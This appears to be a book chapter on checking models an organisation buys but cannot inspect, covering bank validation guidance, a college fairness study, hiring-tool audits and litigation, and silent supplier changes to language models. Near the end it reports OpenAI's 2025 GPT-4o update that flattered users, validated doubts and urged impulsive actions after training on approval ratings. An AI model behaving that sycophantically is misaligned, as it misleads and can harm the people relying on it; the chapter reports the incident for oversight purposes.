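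## How a bank validates a model it bought

Banks have been testing models they did not build for longer than hospitals have. Lenders use credit models to estimate how likely each applicant is to default, and often buy them from vendors that keep the formula and training data secret. US regulators have long advised banks to validate such models before relying on them. In validation, people who neither built the model nor have a stake in it check whether it works for the bank's own customers. These reviewers may also be able to block the model, as both finance boards that Hadley and colleagues described could.

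### The guidance of 2011 and its replacement

In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, usually known by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7. American banks worked from it for 15 years. It applied the same principles to models a bank bought as to models it built.

On 17 April 2026 the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced that guidance with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2. The OCC also withdrew its examiners' handbook on the subject and its 1997 guidance on credit scoring models, according to the accompanying bulletin, the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance still applied in November 2026, when the OCC cited it in a new document for examiners.

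The revision kept the steps of validation but put banks under less pressure to carry them out. The 2011 text called for a review of every model at least once a year, while the revision lets the frequency vary with the model. It also sets no enforceable standards. Examiners will not criticize a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act against unsafe practices that result from poor management of model risk. A validator who wants to delay a profitable model can therefore no longer say that the examiner will insist on it, and has to rely on the bank's own policy.

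The agencies expect the new guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Most American banks are far smaller, and small banks probably depend more on vendors because they can't afford to build models themselves. The guidance can still apply to a smaller bank if it uses many complex models.

The agencies also shortened their advice on bought models, and the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell describes the new expectations as "streamlined". In 2011 the agencies listed what a bank should require from a vendor, including evidence about the design, test results and known limitations. In 2026 they dropped that list. They acknowledged that a bank may not receive the code, data or methodology, but still advised it to understand the model and have its own staff or an outside firm validate it. The 2011 list is still more useful than the 2026 text for a bank negotiating a contract.

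### Effective challenge and the three lines of defence

Both versions rely on what regulators call effective challenge, which means critical analysis by objective people who can find a model's weaknesses and get them fixed. The 2011 guidance says this requires incentives, competence and influence. The city privacy manager who asked vendors for R-squared values wasn't competent to interpret them, and the employees who kept quiet about bias lacked influence.

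The 2011 guidance suggests judging a validation team's influence by cases in which a bank changed a model, or its use of one, because of a validation. A bank can count those cases, and the count is a better measure of the team's power than its place on the organization chart.

The guidance also explains why a bank shouldn't leave the checking to the people who use the model. They are less likely to question a result that benefits them. A loan officer who earns a commission on each loan will complain about a model that refuses good customers, but probably not about one that approves bad ones.

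Banks commonly divide this work into "three lines of defence". Neither version of the guidance uses the phrase, but both describe much the same roles. The first line is the business unit that uses the model, such as the lending department, which is accountable for the model's performance. The second is the risk-control staff, who organize the validation. The third is internal audit, which checks whether the validation happened on time, whether the validators were independent and whether the bank's list of models is complete, but doesn't repeat the validation. If the validators had approved all 30 of the models they reviewed, each within a day, an auditor would have good reason to examine how they reached those decisions.

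In 2011 the regulators wrote that control staff should have the authority to restrict a model's use. The new guidance still calls for people with enough standing to bring about changes, but it doesn't mention that power.

### The steps of a validation

Validators begin with conceptual soundness, or whether the model's design suits its purpose. They look at which variables the vendor chose, what evidence supports the choice and whether the people in the training data resemble the bank's customers. A model trained on borrowers with long credit histories may do badly at a bank that lends mostly to recent immigrants. This step depends heavily on the vendor's documents, and validators can't do much with them if they are as vague as many of the FactSheets that vendors gave American cities. The 2026 guidance suggests that for some models, comparing the results with another model's may be more practical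 than studying the theory.

The bank then runs process checks, which show whether the right data go into the model and the right results come out. Suppose a form records monthly income but the model uses annual income. Every applicant's income would appear to be a twelfth of its real value, even though the model was working correctly. The bank can find this error by tracing a few applications from the form to the score, but it can't check the vendor's code in the same way.

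According to the 2011 guidance, a bank that can't see the code may have to rely more on sensitivity analysis and benchmarking. In sensitivity analysis, validators change an input slightly and see how far the output moves. If an extra $100 of annual income changes an applicant's estimated default risk from 2 to 9 percent, the model is unstable. Validators also change several inputs together, because a model can respond sensibly to income and debt separately but oddly to a combination. They need only black-box access for these tests, but the vendor must let the bank submit invented applications.

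Benchmarking compares the model with a different estimate, such as a credit bureau's score or a simple formula the bank has fitted to its own past loans. A large disagreement is a reason to investigate, but either model could be wrong. The 2011 guidance also warns banks not to be too reassured by agreement. If both models were fitted to data from the same boom years, both may underestimate defaults in a recession.

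Outcomes analysis compares the model's predictions with what happened. The bank is better placed to do this than the vendor, because it knows which borrowers stopped paying and the vendor may not. If a model predicts defaults within a year, the bank has to wait a year for a full test, so the 2011 guidance also recommends early warning measures. One such measure would be the share of borrowers who are a month late after their first quarter. The bank never finds out whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, so a validator can't count the good customers the model wrongly refused, even though those refusals harm the customers and lose the bank business.

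After launch, the bank repeats many of these tests because customers and markets change and the vendor may change the model. It should also track overrides, cases where staff disregard the model's output. If loans that officers approve against the model's recommendation keep performing well, the model probably needs revision. Many companies could add this check with little extra work, because they already have people who accept or reject a system's recommendations.

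Finally, the bank decides how the model may be used. It might approve a model only for existing customers or for loans below $20,000. The 2011 guidance called for rejecting a model whose deficiencies were too severe to fix. It also advised banks to plan for the loss of a vendor's model, and the same plan gives a bank a way to keep lending if it decides to stop using the model.

| Step | Without the vendor's code or data | What the guidance accepts instead |
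|---|---|---|
| Conceptual soundness | Only in part | The vendor's evidence on design, data and limits; comparison with other models |
| Process checks | The bank's own inputs, connections and reports | More sensitivity analysis and benchmarking |
| Benchmark model | Yes | Nothing needed |
| Outcomes analysis | Yes, with the bank's own outcomes | Early warning measures while outcomes are incomplete |
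| Ongoing monitoring | Yes | The vendor's own monitoring in addition, if it shares the results |
| Limits on use | Yes | Nothing needed |

### A band of loans with too many defaults

Suppose a bank uses a model it bought to sort loan applicants into risk bands. The bank makes 5,000 loans in one band, and the model predicts that 2 percent of those borrowers, or 100, will default within a year. In fact, 150 default, or 3 percent.

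If borrowers defaulted independently, the standard deviation of the number of defaults would be the square root of 5,000 × 0.02 × 0.98, or about 9.9. The bank would expect between about 81 and 119 defaults in 95 years out of 100. The observed 150 is about five standard deviations above the expected 100, and the chance of 150 or more would be less than two in a million.

But defaults aren't independent, because a factory closure or a rise in interest rates affects many borrowers together. Even a correlation of 0.001 between any two borrowers' defaults would raise the standard deviation to about 24. The 50 extra defaults would then amount to only about two standard deviations, which is unusual but not extraordinary. A validator who assumes independence will be far too confident that the model is broken.

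Either way, the bank has a problem, because it set its interest rates expecting 100 defaults. But the count doesn't show the cause. The economy may have worsened since the vendor trained the model, or the vendor's borrowers may have differed from the bank's. The bank may be entering incorrect incomes into the model. The vendor may count a default after 120 days without payment while the bank counts one after 90, much as Epic and the Michigan researchers defined sepsis differently.

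The bank can rule out some of these explanations without seeing the model. It can recount the defaults using the vendor's definition and trace a sample of applications to check the incomes. If defaults are also 50 percent above the prediction in every other band, a general cause such as the economy is more likely. If the excess comes almost entirely from loans that one broker arranged, that broker's applications deserve a closer look. If a simple benchmark model had predicted 145 defaults for the same borrowers, the bank's own data showed a risk that the vendor's model missed. The bank would probably need the vendor's help to find out why.

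The bank doesn't have to wait for that. It can multiply the predictions for this band by 1.5, an adjustment bankers call an overlay. The expected total would then match what happened over the past year, but the bank still couldn't tell which borrowers in the band were riskier. It could also lend less to people in this band, or stop using the model for them.

### Reasons for a refusal

A bank also has to explain why it refused someone credit. The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act gives refused applicants the right to specific reasons, and under its implementing regulation, a lender can't just tell applicants that they failed to reach the required score. The lender has this duty even when a vendor's model produced the score.

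Explaining a model's result is difficult when part of the explanation has to come from a supplier. Hopkins and colleagues study this with a simulated hiring tool, but a lender that feeds a supplier's score into its own model is in a similar position. They use a common explanation method, which estimates how much the result would change if each input changed slightly. A company that can test the complete system can estimate this directly. Otherwise it has to combine the supplier's estimate with its own, and any errors in the two also combine.

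Suppose the vendor tells the bank that paying off $1,000 of debt raises an applicant's score by 10 points. The bank estimates that each point lowers the default risk by 0.1 percentage points, so the payment should lower it by 1 percentage point. An applicant who needs a reduction of 2 percentage points would hear that paying off $2,000 is enough. But if the true figures are 8 points and 0.08 percentage points, paying off $1,000 lowers the risk by only 0.64 percentage points, and the applicant has to pay off $3,125. Each company overstated its figure by 25 percent, and together they overstated the effect by 56 percent.

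Errors can also cancel out, so Hopkins and colleagues calculate what happens on average. For a chain of *d* models, they prove a limit on the expected squared error in the final explanation, which has the form

*C*^(*d* − 1) × (error in the first supplier's explanation) + (errors added later in the chain).

The number *C* depends partly on how strongly each model reacts to its inputs and how noisy the explanations are. When *C* is greater than 1, the limit on the error grows exponentially with the length of the chain, and the researchers show that the error can be that large.

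They then tested this on small neural networks trained on artificial data, repeating the simulation 50 times with 100 invented cases each time. As the chains got longer, or each model drew on more suppliers, the combined explanations differed more from those computed with access to the whole system. The combined explanations also consistently recommended larger changes than people needed to make to get a different result. A rejected borrower who follows such advice could spend months paying off the wrong debt. The simulation doesn't show how large the error would be at a real bank, where the chain may contain only two companies.

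A bank could avoid the problem by treating the whole system as a black box. It would resubmit the refused application hundreds or thousands of times with small changes and record the final decisions. Hopkins and colleagues assume that companies rarely do this because of the cost. That assumption seems right for a large language model billed per request, but a conventional credit score costs little to compute, and a vendor could reasonably agree in the contract to allow this testing.

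### How well validation works

There is little public evidence on how many faults bank validators catch. Examiners' findings about individual banks are generally confidential, and neither finance board in Hadley and colleagues' study measured a catch rate. Confidentiality may also slow repairs, because a vendor can hardly correct a weakness that the bank isn't free to describe. The trade group CBA (2025) asked the US government to let banks share supervisory information with their service providers when they need to do so to answer examiners fully.

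Some products reach the validators only after the bank has signed the contract. RiskSpan, a consultancy that advises banks on validation, writes in *Validating Vendor Models* that banks often buy what they think is a simple application and learn afterwards that it is a model requiring validation. RiskSpan has an interest in saying so, but cities had much the same trouble with AI that bypassed their procurement departments.

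Smaller lenders also get less help from their regulators. Bank regulators can examine the technology companies that serve banks, so they may see things the banks can't. In May 2025, GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reported that the National Credit Union Administration has no such authority, although credit unions increasingly rely on these companies for AI. GAO had asked Congress in 2015 to consider granting that authority. GAO also recommended in 2025 that the agency extend its guidance on model risk to more kinds of models. GAO still lists that recommendation as open, although the agency reported in March 2026 that it had launched a web page of AI resources.

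Examiners are now asking banks more questions about AI. By June, they had begun to raise it in routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), which cites Reuters. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that the umbrella group for state regulators, who supervise about 79 percent of US banks, has published questions, document lists and risk tiers for examiners. In October, *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) described regulators' efforts to contain growing AI risks, citing six people familiar with them. This attention may restore some of the influence validators lost in April.

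### Whether the method suits language models

The 2026 guidance excludes generative AI, which includes language models, and agentic AI, which takes actions by itself. The regulators describe both as "novel and rapidly evolving" and leave banks to choose suitable controls under their general risk management. They planned to issue a request "in the near future" for information about the industry's use of AI, but they do not seem to have issued it yet.

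In November the OCC gave its examiners a separate framework, announced in *Super Intelligence* (2026). The title is a recent executive order's term for AI. According to the OCC (2026), a bank's controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of a failure grow, so a simple program that can start payments may need more control than a sophisticated model that only helps draft internal documents. The framework creates no new expectations for banks, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026).

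*Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (Harker, 2026) argues that examiners can use existing tools to make sure AI systems operate safely. *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* (Stanley, 2026) says that generative AI moves too fast for definitive guidance, but that banks must still deal with its risks. Banks can use much of their existing method for language models. They can list the models, define what each one is for, have independent staff test it and limit its use.

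Other parts fit less well, because the traditional steps assume a model that produces a number for a particular purpose. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* says the guidance leaves bankers to sort out many concerns about AI themselves, especially about agents. *Model risk in the age of generative AI* (Xiao, 2026) describes banks racing to understand the risks of systems with many purposes. One assistant might both summarize contracts and answer customers, and good results on the first task are weak evidence of how well it will do the second.

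A language model can also answer the same question differently each time. If it gives a dangerously wrong answer to one question in 5 percent of attempts, a validator who asks once has a 95 percent chance of missing the problem, and one who asks 20 times still has a 36 percent chance. Asking 59 times gives a 95 percent chance of seeing the wrong answer at least once, and the bank would have to repeat this for every important question. Morrison Foerster notes that the OCC's framework allows banks to adapt validation to such variation and to models that suppliers update continuously.

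How well the bank method works depends mostly on the task. Nearly every step applies if a language model sorts complaints into 12 categories. Staff can label 1,000 complaints themselves and compare their labels with the model's, try a simple keyword search as a benchmark, and track how often employees correct a category. If the model writes replies to customers, no later event, such as a loan default, shows which replies were right. A second language model could serve as a benchmark, but it may make the same mistakes.

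The OCC's framework sensibly suggests monitoring rare events that could cause serious harm as well as average performance, but outcomes analysis is much better at detecting a change in the average than a rare event. The bank's procedure would probably reveal the insurer's accuracy gap in Spanish, but not its three wrong refusals a year.

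## How a college tried to correct unequal scores from a model it could not change

A company that buys a model and finds that it scores one group lower than another usually can't retrain it, but it can change how it uses the scores. For example, it could set a different cut-off for each group, or reverse some decisions about people whose scores are close to the cut-off. McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Theatre*, tested six such corrections on student records from a public college in Ontario, Canada.

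The college uses an early warning system to predict which new students are unlikely to finish their programs, so that advisers can contact them. It bought a platform that builds the prediction model automatically. According to earlier fieldwork at the college, its data scientists could supply more kinds of data, but they saw little of how the platform processed the data and couldn't adjust the algorithm it selected.

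### A stand-in for the vendor's model

Because the researchers couldn't apply their corrections to the live system, they trained a model of the same general type on the college's records and treated it as a vendor's model they couldn't change. The data covered 168,550 students at the start of their first semester, 97,599 domestic and 70,951 international. About half the records went into training, and a quarter into calibrating the scores and setting up the corrections. The results below come from the remaining 42,138.

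The researchers were therefore simulating the limits of a vendor contract, and they can't say how closely their model's predictions match the real system's. The college also had the training data, which most buyers lack, because the data were its own records. But the simulation was stricter than most contracts in one respect, since it ruled out sending the model an altered student record to see how the score changes. Ordinary black-box access allows this test, and bank validators run it routinely.

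The system can make two kinds of error. It can miss a struggling student, who then never appears on an adviser's list. It can also list a successful student, which uses up an appointment and may make the student feel judged. "Struggling" is shorthand for anyone the college counts as unsuccessful, which means anyone who doesn't finish within the allowed time, including students who transfer elsewhere or run out of money.

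Calibration adjusts a model's scores so that about 80 of every 100 students with a score of 80 percent do succeed. After calibration but before any other correction, the model predicted that 91.6 percent of international students and 75.6 percent of domestic students would succeed. It missed 56.3 percent of the struggling international students and 43.8 percent of the struggling domestic ones. In McConvey and colleagues' tables, the gap in predicted success grew from 15.2 points to 16.0 after calibration, and the gap in the share of struggling students missed grew from 3.9 points to 12.5. They nevertheless write that calibration reduced the disparities between groups.

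The study's error rates imply that about 84 percent of the international students and 66 percent of the domestic ones succeeded, a gap of almost 19 points. The model's 16-point gap therefore slightly understated the difference, even though it looks like bias against domestic students. The researchers couldn't determine whether international students' higher scores came from selective admissions, different support or bias in the model.

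### Why the fairness measures conflict

The study uses three common measures of fairness. Statistical parity means the system lists the same share of each group. Equal opportunity means successful students in each group are equally likely to stay off the list. Equalized odds also requires the system to miss the same share of struggling students in each group.

When groups succeed at different rates, even a perfect model can't satisfy all three. If 340 of 1,000 domestic students and 160 of 1,000 international students are struggling, a perfect model would list exactly those students and make no errors, but it would list 34 percent of the domestic students and 16 percent of the international students. To list 250 students from each group, the college would have to leave out 90 struggling domestic students and list 90 successful international ones.

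An imperfect model can satisfy equalized odds and still give warnings that are more reliable for one group than the other. Suppose it satisfies equalized odds by listing 60 percent of the struggling students and 10 percent of the successful ones in each group. Its domestic list would contain 204 struggling students and 66 successful ones, while its international list would contain 96 and 84. Of the listed domestic students, 76 percent would be struggling, compared with 53 percent of the listed international students.

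Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved in 2016 that no score can be equally reliable for both groups and also have equal error rates, unless the predictions are perfect or the groups succeed equally often. The proof applies to developers who can change a model's weights as well as to the college, which could not.

### What the corrections did

Some of the corrections changed few or no predictions. Fitting a separate adjustment to each group's scores altered none of the 42,138 predictions in the comparison of domestic and international students. Moving a single cut-off for everyone altered 942. This narrowed the gap to 12.2 points by predicting success for more domestic students, which raised the share of struggling domestic students missed to 49.9 percent. The researchers had also chosen a seventh method, but it worked only for attributes with two groups and would have needed months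 of computing for a single comparison.

The table shows the corrections with larger effects, including a rerun of one. The last column is calculated from the study's rates for the two groups.

| Correction | Gap in predicted success | Struggling domestic students missed | Struggling international students missed | Share of all students listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.0 points | 43.8% | 56.3% | 18% |
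| Reverse borderline cases, favouring the smaller group | 20.8 points | 38.4% | 58.2% | 20% |
| Reverse borderline cases, favouring the group with lower predicted success | 8.7 points | 49.9% | 46.2% | 17% |
| Use a second model to find biased predictions | 20.0 points | 43.8% | 77.3% | 16% |
| Set a cut-off for each group that lists about half of it | 3.4 points, in favour of domestic students | 16.4% | 8.7% | 54% |

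The borderline method applies to students with a 40 to 60 percent predicted chance of success. It predicts success for those in the group it treats as disadvantaged and failure for the others. The researchers' code treated the smallest group, international students, as disadvantaged. International students already had the higher predicted success rate, so the method widened the gap to 20.8 points.

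Another correction used a second, simpler model, trained on the college's records, to estimate how each prediction would change if the student belonged to the other group. It also favoured the smallest group. It changed 706 predictions, all for international students, and removed those students from the advisers' lists. The share of struggling international students missed rose from 56.3 to 77.3 percent. The study's rates imply that about 580 of the 706 were struggling.

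Setting a separate cut-off for each group nearly eliminated the gap and missed far fewer struggling students, but it listed half the student body, and any system that lists that many will miss few who are struggling. McConvey and colleagues judge that advisers can handle about 8 to 25 percent of students, based on the earlier fieldwork and the shares of different groups that the model already listed. At a college with 3,000 new students and 15 advisers, listing half would give each adviser 100 students to contact in the first weeks of term, while listing 25 percent would give each 50.

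The researchers use the term "fairness theatre" for a correction that makes the figures on a dashboard look fairer while the errors students face stay the same or get worse. Their clearest case is a gender correction that was supposed to bring women and men within 5 points of each other on equal opportunity. Before the correction, 96.6 percent of successful women and 93.1 percent of successful men stayed off the list, and afterwards nearly all of them did. But the share of struggling women who were missed rose from 56.1 to 83.7 percent, and the share of struggling men rose from 40.6 to 73.4 percent.

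Women and men were already within 5 points of each other before this correction. The outlier was a third category, which combined students of other genders with those whose gender the college didn't know. Only 42 students in the test data were in this category, and the model had correctly predicted success for 12 of the 18 who succeeded. The correction apparently changed 4,842 predictions mainly to close the gap with this group. Anyone who compared the number of missed students before and after would have rejected it.

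### Whether access was the problem

McConvey and colleagues conclude that a college that buys a locked model can only make adjustments that can't change the source of the inequity. They also write that the college can't detect or override a correction that helps the wrong group. This second claim is hard to reconcile with their results, because they detected the failures using scores, group labels and recorded outcomes, all of which the college has.

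The rule that equated a small group with a disadvantaged one was in the researchers' code, so a team could change it without changing the model. When the researchers changed the rule to favour the group with lower predicted success and reran the borderline method, the gap fell to 8.7 points. The method with the second model changed no predictions under the new rule, because other parts of it also relied on the disadvantaged group being the smaller one. A team would have had to rewrite or drop that method, but could have done either without the weights.

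The target of listing half the students was also a choice. A target of 20 percent for each group would have stayed within the advisers' capacity, but it would have missed more struggling domestic students than the uncorrected model did.

It is less clear which version of the borderline method was better for students. The rerun narrowed the gap, but the study's rates imply that it missed about 510 more struggling domestic students than the uncorrected model and about 280 fewer international ones. The version that widened the gap missed about 450 fewer struggling domestic students and 50 more international ones, but it also needlessly listed about 600 more successful domestic students. If a call from an adviser helps, the college might reasonably prefer the version with the wider gap. McConvey and colleagues note that there is limited evidence that such calls keep students enrolled, so the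 college would need to find out whether they do before choosing.

The researchers also didn't compare their results with what a team with full access could have achieved. They had trained the stand-in themselves, so they could have retrained it with a fairness requirement and tested the new version on the same 42,138 students. The study shows that these six corrections worked poorly as implemented, but without that comparison it doesn't show that the lack of access was the reason. The researchers cite earlier tests in which people with full access to a model ran into similar trade-offs.

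Access to the model might still have helped, because retraining it with better data might separate struggling students from successful ones more accurately and reduce both kinds of error. Adjusting a score can't add information to it. But the stand-in used only what the college knew at enrolment, and grades from the first few weeks would probably have improved it more than access to the weights. The researchers built a reasonably accurate model from the college's records, so a college with a capable data scientist could replace its vendor's model altogether. Most buyers lack that option, including an insurer that rents a large language model.

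### Selection rates in hiring

Employers are in a similar position when they screen job applicants with a vendor's software. They can't change the model, but they can calculate each group's selection rate, the share of its applicants that the software advances. Suppose the software advances 300 of 1,000 male applicants and 210 of 1,000 female applicants. The selection rates are 30 and 21 percent, and dividing the lower by the higher gives an impact ratio of 0.70.

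A low ratio is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't identify the cause. More women may have applied for the most competitive jobs, so the employer should calculate the ratio for each job. It should do the same for each stage of hiring. If the ratio is 0.70 for the tool's ratings but recruiters then interview equal shares of the men and women with strong ratings, the difference arises at the rating stage.

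The ratio also depends on which outcome the employer counts. At the Ontario college, the predicted success rate for domestic students was 83 percent of the rate for international students, but the model listed domestic students at almost three times the rate of international students. An employer whose software passes most applicants should compare rejection rates as well.

All of this requires knowing which group each applicant belongs to. The college had usable records for age, gender and residency, but only 47 percent of student records showed whether the student was the first in their family to attend college, so the researchers left that attribute out of the comparison.

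### New York City's bias audits

New York City requires some employers to publish figures like these. Since July 2023, Local Law 144 has allowed employers to use an automated hiring tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. They must also post a summary of the audit and notify candidates. *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026) reports that penalties start at $500 and that auditors compare groups by race or ethnicity and by sex. An employer worried about bias by age or disability would have to test for more than the law requires.

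*Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) points out that the law doesn't require employers to do anything about a disparity, and that employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them. The paper cites Groves and colleagues, who found only 19 published audits from the law's first six months. That number is hard to interpret, because an employer with no published audit may be breaking the law, may have decided that the law doesn't apply to its tool, or may not use such a tool.

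The published audits also vary in what they can show. Cen and Alur note that the city's rules do not specify whether the auditor examines the tool alone or the whole hiring decision, or how the auditor gets access to the tool. An audit of the tool alone could find equal ratings even if recruiters gave those ratings more weight for one group than for another. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) analysed audits conducted under the law and identified challenges including data reliability and the inclusion of demographic groups. They work for Eticas.ai, which developed software to help employers comply.

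The city has struggled to enforce the law. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the New York State Comptroller's office examined enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025. In its December 2025 audit, the office called enforcement "ineffective" and criticized how the city handled complaints and how accurately it reviewed compliance, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that state auditors found 17 instances of potential noncompliance among 32 companies, where the city's agency had found one. The agency had particular trouble when employers neither posted an audit nor disclosed that they used AI, which is when applicants most need its help.

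### Mobley v. Workday

A federal court in California is considering whether a vendor can be liable when employers use its hiring software. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday in February 2023. He says he was rejected for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's tools, according to Dayton's BIN 1340's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). The judge dismissed the claim that Workday meant to discriminate but let the case continue on the theory of disparate impact, under which a seemingly neutral practice can be unlawful if it disproportionately harms a protected group.

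Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) reports that the court found Workday was not an employment agency but could plausibly be the employers' "agent", because they had delegated to it part of the work of advancing and rejecting candidates. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) describes one of the disputed tools, Candidate Skills Match, which compares the skills in an application with those in the job posting and reports the match as strong, good, fair or low. Employers can turn it on or off. The order allowed other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim, and more than 15,000 have done so.

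Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the judge let further claims proceed under California law. She also allowed a claim that the software can screen out people with disabilities through indirect signs such as employment gaps. Workday responded that its technology considers only job qualifications and that it rigorously tests its products for harm to protected groups. That response doesn't settle the dispute about indirect signs, because an employment gap can look like a fact about qualifications.

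The plaintiffs asked in September to represent much larger classes of applicants. Workday opposed this on 10 November and asked the judge to break up the existing age group, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday argues that it made none of the hiring decisions and that there is no evidence its AI features scored most of the 15,000. HR Dive reports that it has also argued that federal age discrimination law doesn't let job applicants bring disparate-impact claims. The judge will hear both requests on 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether Workday's tools discriminate.

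Workday argues that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data obtained for the case contain no ages. To win on disparate impact, the plaintiffs must identify a practice and show that it caused a significant disparity. An employer that has recorded each applicant's age group, the tool's rating and the recruiter's decision can look for a disparity before anyone sues. If it has relied on the vendor's assurances and kept none of these records, it may be unable to show that the tool was harmless, even if it was.

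Workday also says that applicants reported the same results, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and the nearly 500 that had not. That is weak evidence, because most applications fail anyway. According to figures the plaintiffs cite, employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday's recruiting software in 2024 and made about 27 million offers, or fewer than 8 for every 100 applications. If a tool halved older applicants' chances from 8 percent to 4, more than 90 percent of them would report rejection or silence with or without the tool.

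A single employer could run a better test by comparing the selection rates of older and younger applicants before and after it turned the feature on. It would need to know the date it did so and whether the vendor changed the tool during the period being compared.

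## When the supplier changes a model already in use

An employer that compares selection rates before and after turning on a feature needs the rest of the tool to stay the same. A company that rents a language model can't count on that, because the supplier runs the model on its own machines and can change it overnight without changing the product's name or price. The company may then be using a different model from the one it tested before launch.

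### How a model changes under the same name

Developers often keep training a model after release, for example to block newly discovered ways around its safeguards, and then replace the old weights with the new ones. A supplier can also rewrite the system prompt without changing the weights. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) reports three such incidents in 2025 with the chatbot Grok on the social network X, two of them blamed on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

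Large models are expensive to run, so suppliers have a reason to compress them. One method is quantization, which stores each weight with fewer digits. This saves memory but slightly alters the answers. Suppliers can also route some requests to a smaller model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes how a supplier could do either without telling customers. Faults in the software that runs the model can also make the answers worse, even when the weights are correct.

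Ordinary monitoring tends to miss these changes because it counts failed requests, and a changed model still answers. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) gives the example of GPT-4 in March 2023, when developers noticed that it was following instructions differently and writing code in another style. No monitoring alert went off, and forum posts revealed the change about a week after it began.

### What a pinned version guarantees

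Many suppliers offer "pinned" versions, usually model names that include a date or version number, and indicate that these will stay the same. A pinned version should protect a company from planned updates to the weights, but it does not protect against faults in the serving software. Customers have also had no practical way to check that a pinned version has stayed the same.

Some suppliers seem to keep a model version unchanged. Chauvin and colleagues detected no change between June and December 2025 in the August 2024 version of GPT-4o served by OpenAI. They did detect a change in GPT-4o served by Microsoft's Azure, so a model's stability may depend on which company serves it.

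A supplier can also keep a version number in use after replacing the model it refers to. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) reports that in January 2026 Together AI, which rents out other developers' models, began redirecting requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model with about twice as many weights. Together AI announced this in its public changelog, but a customer who didn't read it could have gone on requesting the old model and receiving answers from the new one.

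Pinning fixes only the model version, so the insurer's vendor could pin the language model inside the claims assistant and still rewrite the assistant's instructions every week.

### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out a new version of GPT-4o to ChatGPT users. OpenAI later explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the new model was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial when tested alone. One of them used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal, and such ratings can favour agreeable answers.

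Before launch, OpenAI's standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. None of the launch evaluations specifically measured sycophancy. Some of the company's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt "slightly off", but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI launched the model based on the evaluation results and the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision.

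By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded from usage data and user feedback that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night as a quick fix. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. People outside the company had noticed too. Fortune (2025) quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, as saying the behaviour contradicted the company's published guidelines. OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle.

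A deploying company could easily make the same mistake, since user satisfaction is often the easiest thing to measure. If the claims assistant started agreeing with handlers' apparent opinions, they would probably rate it more highly. The insurer could check for this by submitting each of several claims twice, once with a note that the handler suspects fraud and once with a note that the handler believes the customer. If the recommendations follow the notes more often than they did last month, the assistant has become more sycophantic, even if its ratings have gone up.

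### The faults in Claude's serving systems

In August and early September 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models complained that answers had become worse or inconsistent. Anthropic traced the complaints to three faults, which InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) describes from the company's own account. The first fault sent requests to the wrong servers, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16 percent of requests to Sonnet 4. The second, a misconfiguration, corrupted the output of three models for four to nine days. The third was in a compiler, which translates the model's calculations into instructions for a chip, and it affected Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

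Customers described different symptoms depending on which fault they hit. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, some saw odd characters or broken code, while others just got weaker answers. Anthropic said the reports were a confusing mix that didn't point to any single cause. In its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic dates one fault from 5 August to 4 September and thanks users for "detailed community reports" that helped it isolate the bugs.

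Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline that users were noticing because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, according to the company's explanation, which Willison quotes in *Anthropic*. Privacy controls also limited which conversations engineers could examine. Staff saw complaints increase online but did not connect them to a routine change in how the company spread requests across its servers, according to *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), an unofficial summary of the company's account.

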